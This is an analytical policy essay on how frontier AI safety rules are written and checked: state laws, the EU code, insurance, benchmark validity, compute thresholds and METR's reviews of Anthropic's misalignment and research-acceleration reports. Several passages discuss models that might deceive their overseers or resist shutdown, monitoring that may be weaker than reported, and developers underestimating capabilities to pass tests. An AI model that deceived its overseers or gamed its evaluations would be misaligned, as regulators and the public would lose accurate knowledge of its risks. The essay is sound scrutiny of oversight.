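California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including security, outside evaluation and the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

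The company sets those thresholds itself. The law does not specify how to test a model, how reliable the test must be or which safeguards are sufficient. Read literally, the law would allow a company to choose a threshold that its models were unlikely to reach for years, as long as it followed its framework and described it honestly.

The legislature did define a catastrophe. A model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so harm from separate incidents is not added together. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

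Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent. The law bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and it protects employees working on catastrophic risk who report a violation.

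A developer may also change its framework without the state's approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to break a commitment can therefore remove it first, though it has to do so in public. California enforces whatever the company's current framework contains, whereas the actuaries could not change the definition in Washington's title insurance law.

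SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing remedies, so a person harmed by a model can still sue a developer that complied. But a court might treat compliance as a sign of reasonable care, much as judges inferred fair treatment from employers' grievance procedures. The law provides a safe harbour only for incident reports. California may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that meets the federal standard then also satisfies the state's reporting rules.

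OpenAI had asked for a much broader exception. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies could run tests a state could not, including some that require secret information. That is a good reason for a state to use their results, but the proposal would have counted a company as compliant for signing an agreement, whatever the tests later found.

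New York's law ended up close to California's. The legislature's original bill, the RAISE Act, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard the developer did not control. A first violation could have cost $10 million and later ones $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the changes replaced much of the bill's text with text from California's law.

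The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers again choose their own thresholds but must describe them "in detail". They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department, which also regulates New York's insurers, could write rules that make the duties more demanding than California's or leave them as general as they are now.

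### From company practice to statute

The public record shows fairly clearly how frontier safety frameworks moved from companies into law. After the first companies published theirs, 16 developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently. It then made the frameworks compulsory. New York's legislators repeated the finding almost word for word.

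The legislators took from industry a type of document in which the company sets its own thresholds. Neither statute includes any particular company's threshold. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the California bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which are all advocacy groups. These groups had reason to propose a modest bill, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter one in 2024 and companies cannot easily oppose a duty they say they already meet. So a metric can reach a statute in the form its industry prefers even when the industry's critics sponsor the bill.

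By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is not enough to show capture. The laws moved policy towards more disclosure, and a company can no longer ignore its framework without legal risk. The New York amendments look more like weak capture, since they removed a limit on releasing dangerous models. Industry opposition also led New York to drop a requirement for outside audits, according to a report by the publication Transformer quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Illinois included an outside audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

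The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), argues that the three states have together created something close to a national framework. That framework could be temporary, because the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to override state laws on AI development, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. But Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that some states were regulating AI more, six months after President Trump had warned them not to.

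### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Suppliers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act describes these duties only briefly, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the details. Thirteen independent experts wrote the first code with comments from more than 1,000 organisations and individuals, including the developers, and finished it in July 2025.

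The code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did, must show this another way. Only a harmonised technical standard, not the code, can create a presumption of conformity, but signing probably makes a company's dealings with the European Commission easier because both sides know what evidence to expect.

A signatory still writes its own framework and chooses the levels of risk at which it will act. The code restricts these choices more than the American laws do. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also use outside evaluators in most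 cases and send the framework to the Commission's AI Office.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Risk tiers, acceptable risk and most tests |
| Officials or outside experts fix | Ten subjects and the definition of catastrophe | The same, with more detail required | Four risks, and outside evaluation in most cases |
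| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In use, with fines under the Act possible since August 2026 |

The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code. The fine could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. These powers make it harder for a developer to use the European version of the framework to protect itself, provided the Commission is willing to use them against companies whose expertise it needs.

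### European technical standards

The AI Act relies on technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, and price life and health insurance. Providers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

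The presumption has practical value even if nobody goes to court. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, but providers of certain biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, need an outside certifier unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or similar specifications issued by the Commission. A standard can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company examines the product before it goes on sale. National authorities can still act against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's health, safety or rights.

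In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and they gave the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. This count of individuals is a reasonable guide to who took part, but it doesn't show who controlled the result, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes and one country's delegation can include people from several sectors.

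The committee has to turn requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy into something a company can check. Many people with the necessary expertise work for AI companies. Participation also takes years and is usually unpaid, which favours organisations that can spare staff. A standard might reasonably let the provider set the required accuracy, because the right figure differs between a medical scanner and a tool for sorting job applications. But a provider could then gain the presumption of conformity by documenting a target it chose itself, and the standard would work much like a frontier safety framework.

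The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and companies argued that they could not prepare without standards. The EU then amended the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

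The committee's delay shows another way a privately written metric can protect companies. Once legislators treat a standard as necessary for compliance, the duty may have to wait until the standard is ready. For life and health insurers, this means 16 more months before European AI rules cover their pricing models. The committee had a large task, and nothing suggests it was late on purpose.

### The Illinois bill to limit liability

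Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have given AI developers a safe harbour from liability for "critical harms". A developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report summarising its safety assessments. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by either a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human involvement.

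The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, thresholds and safeguards. The bill set no minimum quality for any of these and appointed nobody to review them. A developer could carelessly design its test for biological risk, miss a dangerous capability and release a model that an attacker then used to kill 150 people. The victims' families would be unable to recover damages from the developer, because carelessness is neither intent nor recklessness. The shield covered only disasters above the bill's threshold of harm, so ordinary liability law would have applied if the attack had killed 90 people, injured nobody else and done little damage to property.

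A developer with a similar protocol could also satisfy the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements under Article 56, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI had proposed the same two routes to California six months earlier. There is no direct evidence that the company wrote this part of the bill, and its letter to California did not ask for immunity from lawsuits. Another clause accepted compliance with a similar law in another state, so a developer could have used its compliance with SB 53, which leaves victims' rights intact, to gain protection from lawsuits by victims in Illinois.

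This is the closest of the AI measures described here to a regulatory shield, because meeting the conditions would have ended a lawsuit without any inquiry into whether the protocol was adequate. Legal scholars objected on similar grounds. Anat Lior said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that people who carry on highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil called the publication requirements very weak in exchange for "near total protection".

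OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, argued that inconsistent state rules could create friction without improving safety, according to PPC Land (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available. Consistency is a reasonable aim, but Illinois could have achieved it without granting immunity by copying California's law. Anthropic opposed the bill, which it called a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and backed a rival one, SB 3261. That bill would require developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection, according to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026).

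OpenAI changed its position in May, when Niedermeyer told the state senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", as Transformer reported. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for approval. This explanation fits the letter to California, which concerned compliance, but it fits the April statement less well, because limiting liability was the bill's central provision and the spokesperson had endorsed the bill's approach without reservation.

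The bill probably had little chance by then. Cunningham had told Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. The bill missed its committee deadline on May 22 and went back to the Assignments committee without a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Both companies had by then endorsed SB 315, a successor to Anthropic's preferred bill. SB 315 passed that month, Zimmermann reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). Their support suggests that large developers can accept enforceable frameworks, and even audits, if the alternative is a patchwork of stricter laws. It also fits Ochigame's observation that large firms may prefer moderate regulation to none.

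A milder safe harbour is already in force in Texas. Since January 2026, a state law has banned AI systems built for certain harmful purposes, including unlawful discrimination. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework. The law names one such framework, the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Because the ban applies mainly to intentional conduct, this defence matters less than it would in a negligence case. The intent requirement itself protects companies more because, as in the insurance legislators' definition of proxy discrimination, a disproportionate effect on a protected group is not enough to prove a violation.

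### Industry bodies and certificates

SB 53 also lets industry bodies influence the law indirectly. A developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious source of such practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes guidance on writing frameworks and testing for dangerous capabilities. The statute does not mention the forum or require anyone to follow its advice, but an official investigating a member company would probably use documents that the members wrote to determine the industry's consensus.

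MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, has produced something closer to a pass mark. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, sends a chatbot thousands of prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades it by how often it gives an unsafe answer. Most grades are relative. A system earns "good" if it gives roughly as many unsafe answers as a reference made up of small, openly available models. The grades help buyers compare products but do not show whether the remaining harm is acceptable. The benchmark also cannot detect a model that answers politely but acts dangerously when working as an agent.

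A company can have an outside auditor certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, for example whether it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. In the earlier ladder example, the certificate would show that a manufacturer has an orderly process for designing ladders, not how much weight any ladder can hold. Certification gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, and the European committee has been writing a separate standard for quality management. Still, a company can cite the certificate in its framework as evidence that it follows international standards, and customers may ask for it in contracts.

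AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks for businesses with limited supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, created it to link certification to insurance. The standard covers areas including security, reliability and harmful output, and an agent that passes an audit can qualify for insurance against some of the losses it might cause. If large customers refuse to buy uninsured agents and insurers refuse to cover uncertified ones, companies will have to meet the standard to sell agents to those customers, even if no law requires it.

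### Can insurers make AI safer?

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that insurers will have to measure AI risks accurately to profit, and will then charge safer companies less. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout was consulting for it, so all three had a commercial interest in the idea. Their best precedent is the crash-testing institute that American car insurers fund. They also mention a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also contributed, and the institute did not exist until 1959.

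Trout (2025) argues more cautiously, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and pricing more than make up for the carelessness that being insured encourages. Trout thinks insurers can do the most good where companies would otherwise have too little reason to take care, such as when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. A developer with $5 billion in assets would lose the same $5 billion whether an accident caused $5 billion or $50 billion in damage. An insurer that sold it $20 billion of additional cover would have a strong reason to prevent the larger accident. But the insurer's loss would stop at $20 billion, so it would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that.

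Schwarcz, who also helped to define proxy discrimination, is more doubtful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on two decades of cyber insurance. Insurers had few reliable figures on most kinds of cyberattack because victims did not have to report them. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

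Frontier AI is even harder to insure. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, far too few for a reliable risk class. None has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes, so insurers have no past claims from which to calculate an expected cost. They would have to rely on expert judgment and on tests that the developers largely designed.

Schwarcz and Wolff also found that cyber insurers struggled to tell how careful their customers were. Insurers relied on questionnaires, partly because customers could switch to a less demanding competitor. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a business that spent money on better security often paid no less for its insurance. They required common protections but had little evidence of which ones worked best. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged anyone from recording what had gone wrong,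 in case the record helped someone sue.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, views the same history more favourably. She credits nervous cyber insurers with popularising a standard precaution, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two accounts are compatible, because insurers can spread a sensible practice without being able to measure how much it reduces risk. There is less agreement on the equivalent practice for AI.

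The large insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought regulators' permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to a Financial Times report that Riedenstein cites. She argues that the loss of cover will push companies towards stronger safety standards. That is plausible for a business deciding whether to let a chatbot answer its customers. But losing cover puts less direct pressure on the company that built the underlying model, especially if that company is rich enough to go without insurance.

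The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could price crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to count. Trout does not expect the market to control catastrophic risks by itself. He proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Under joint ownership, each company would help pay for the others' accidents and so would have a reason to check on them. But the shared insurer would also write safety tests for its owners, who might agree on an easy test to keep premiums low.

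Any such scheme also depends on liability, since a developer that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability insurance. SB 3444 would have removed most liability for the disasters that Trout wants insurers to cover. Federal law, by contrast, requires American nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. PPC Land notes that the industry's insurance pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But nuclear operators must also follow detailed government safety rules, and Weil warned Politico that covering AI's worst risks without similar rules would amount to giving up on reducing those risks.

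Schwarcz and Wolff would start with compulsory reporting, and they praise SB 53 for taking this approach. The law's $1 million limit on penalties applies only to violations of SB 53 itself, and victims can still seek damages under other laws, though Schwarcz and Wolff describe the limit as applying even to incidents that kill more than 50 people. The reports may also help insurers less than Schwarcz and Wolff hope, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and from 2027 will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. An insurer pricing a policy for one developer would still have to ask that developer for the details.

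## What company-written AI safety metrics measure and who can check them

A developer that wants to show its model is safe must choose what to measure, how to score the results, where to set the limit and who may see the evidence. American state laws leave nearly all of these choices to the developer. Each choice can favour the developer, sometimes unintentionally, and an outsider who sees only the final result may not be able to tell.

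### Safety scores that follow general ability

In 2024 a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, asked whether popular safety tests measured anything that ordinary tests of ability missed. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If z(i, j) is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and w(j) is that benchmark's weight, then

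capability(i) = w(1) × z(i, 1) + … + w(12) × z(i, 12)

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

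Here n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. If the two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A high correlation means the safety benchmark measures little that the ability tests didn't already measure.

Many laboratories treated tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences as a measure of alignment. Ren and colleagues reported that scores on two of these tests correlated strongly with models' capability and the computing power used to train them. For MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, the correlations were 79% with capability and 80% with computing power. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, both were about 62%. By comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company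 could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher alignment scores as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The evidence for Chatbot Arena is weaker than for MT-Bench. With 26 models, a correlation of 62% has a margin of error from roughly 30% to 80%, which includes values the researchers counted as low (below 40%). Even a low correlation would not have shown that a safety test was good, because random safety scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

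Actuarial fairness gave insurers a similar advantage, because it rewarded the accurate pricing they already wanted. But insurers defined fairness as accuracy, whereas these safety scores only happened to rise with ability among 2024 models and might not in later ones. Also, no American state has made a high MT-Bench score legal proof of safety.

The comparison with insurers fails more seriously for frontier safety frameworks. Their main tests measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a more capable model is more likely to exceed the limit. A developer that wanted to pass would have to underestimate its model's abilities, perhaps by giving it few attempts or poor tools. Doing so may let the developer release the model sooner, whereas an insurer loses money when it underestimates its customers' costs.

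### Benchmarks that wear out or contain mistakes

Most benchmarks also become saturated within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The leading models then score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. A saturated test of hacking can show that a model has passed an old limit but not by how much. The paper proposes a statistical model that puts every AI model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Researchers can then compare two AI models that were never given the same test through other models that were given both tests. The scale still depends on which benchmarks go into it and on assumptions about how difficulty varies, and these assumptions later became important in a dispute over Anthropic's rate of progress.

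Answer keys can be wrong as well. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard questions, and found 16 where the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that got all 99 right would score about 84%. The sample included only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the exam. In a test of dangerous knowledge, mistakes like these would make a model look safer than it is, because the scorer would mark some correct answers wrong.

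### One attempt or many

Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a crime. If an attacker tries 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For that chance to fall to 5%, the model could fail only about once in 2,000 requests. To show a rate this low with 95% confidence, a company would need nearly 6,000 test requests without a failure.

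Real attempts are not independent. If the model always complies on a few topics and always refuses on the rest, repeating a refused request doesn't help the attacker. But an attacker can learn from each refusal and reword the request, and a company can block an account that keeps asking. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also reports how many attempts testers had, how much they knew about the safeguards and whether it would have blocked their accounts.

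The number of attempts matters just as much in tests of dangerous ability. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards once a model can solve more than half of 100 hacking exercises. If the model solves 40 with one attempt at each exercise and 60 with ten attempts, both results are accurate, but only the second triggers the safeguards. The second is also more relevant if a criminal could cheaply run the model ten times and easily see which attempt had worked.

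METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR publishes one figure for tasks the model completes half the time and another, always much shorter, for those it completes 80% of the time. For example, if the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time will complete 4-hour tasks 80% of the time. It will reach 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. A company would prefer to quote the 16-hour figure when selling the model as an assistant, and one of the shorter figures when arguing that the model is not a hacking threat.

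A stricter scoring method is to count a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly every time, across repeated tries and reworded versions. A model that is right 97% of the time on a single try would solve about 86% of the questions under this rule, given five independent tries at each. A company could apply the same rule to refusals by counting a harmful request as safely handled only if the model refused every version of it.

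### How the companies have revised their frameworks

Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have revised theirs several times, and the table lists some of the main changes.

| Company | Version | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | A limit for AI that speeds up AI research | Up to six months between full tests instead of three |
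| Anthropic | May 2025 | None of note | Security rules no longer cover sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review | Commitment to slow or stop on its own |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A limit for AI self-improvement | Persuasion as a tracked risk |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Plans for models that might deceive their overseers | None of note |
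| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown | None of note |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made nearly opposite decisions about the risk of AI persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. By then both companies had signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to assess manipulation, so OpenAI still had to assess it.

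OpenAI's 2025 version also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves less when a similar model is already available elsewhere. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for the rest.

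Anthropic made its most disputed change to the policy in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who wrote that the third version abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier, which pausing alone would make difficult.

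Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Anthropic introduced this framework to comply with California's law. A developer can therefore leave some of its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. Amodei again cited flexibility in defense, and a company that faces fines for breaking a promise does have reason to word it cautiously.

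Some revisions are probably improvements, because the first frameworks described models that did not exist yet, and companies had little experience of testing for the dangers they listed. To judge a revision, readers need to know whether the company changed its limit because it had learned that the old one was a poor guide to danger, or because its models were about to reach it, but the new version rarely makes this clear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

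Two companies may set very different limits for the same danger. In 2024 Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research as roughly two years of progress in one, compared with the average pace from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its highest level for self-improvement at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress doubled would be close to Anthropic's limit but well short of OpenAI's.

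### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Legislators chose one important threshold themselves. The California and New York laws treat a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Researchers often estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

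Researchers who studied compute thresholds mostly worried that the thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or raise the threshold over time.

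In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates, Kaplan added, had typically been too high. The next day, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that this would undermine international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. In the online discussion there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's most powerful ones could have used more.

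Nesov's point also matters for the state laws. They cover a developer with even one model above the threshold, so Anthropic is not exempt merely because most of its models fall below it. But California requires a report on a model's risks and tests before release only if that model is above the threshold. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, while a less open company could omit them for models below the threshold.

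Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to avoid the threshold, since using less computing power also saves money. The threshold has become dated because training methods have improved. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that.

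*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised regulators to update compute limits and combine them with other measures. From 2027, California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definition. Kumar and Manning considered a moving limit that would cover models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, and expected it to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the number manageable but would not solve the problem of efficient models, since if the largest run used 10^27 operations, the limit would be 10^26 again.

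AI companies have proposed an alternative based on pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert this into perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of 8, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. He suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

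Unlike training compute, loss falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method, so it would reflect some gains that the legal threshold misses. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and welcomed the idea, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could stay within an agreed loss limit and still make its models much more capable. Outsiders would also need the company's help to check the figure, because loss depends on the text used to measure it.

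### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Most outsiders cannot repeat a developer's internal tests, so they depend on evaluators the developer allows in. One such evaluator, METR, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR is not entirely independent of the industry, since it acknowledges that the companies it assesses have given it access to models and free usage, but its reviews have often been critical.

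In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

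In October, METR reviewed another section of Anthropic's August report, which covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and gave little credit to the company's safeguards or training.

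Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, the assessment may not hold for the next model.

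### Was Anthropic's research moving twice as fast?

METR's most detailed study concerned the pace of Anthropic's research. From August to October 2026, its staff examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

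METR based its estimate partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, much as Ho and colleagues do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before in the main analysis. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. A company with a limit of 2 could therefore have chosen a reasonable analysis that put it above the limit or one that put it below.

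The cause of the acceleration matters as well as its size. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That would reach a threshold of 2 for total acceleration, but not a threshold of 2 for the part due to AI.

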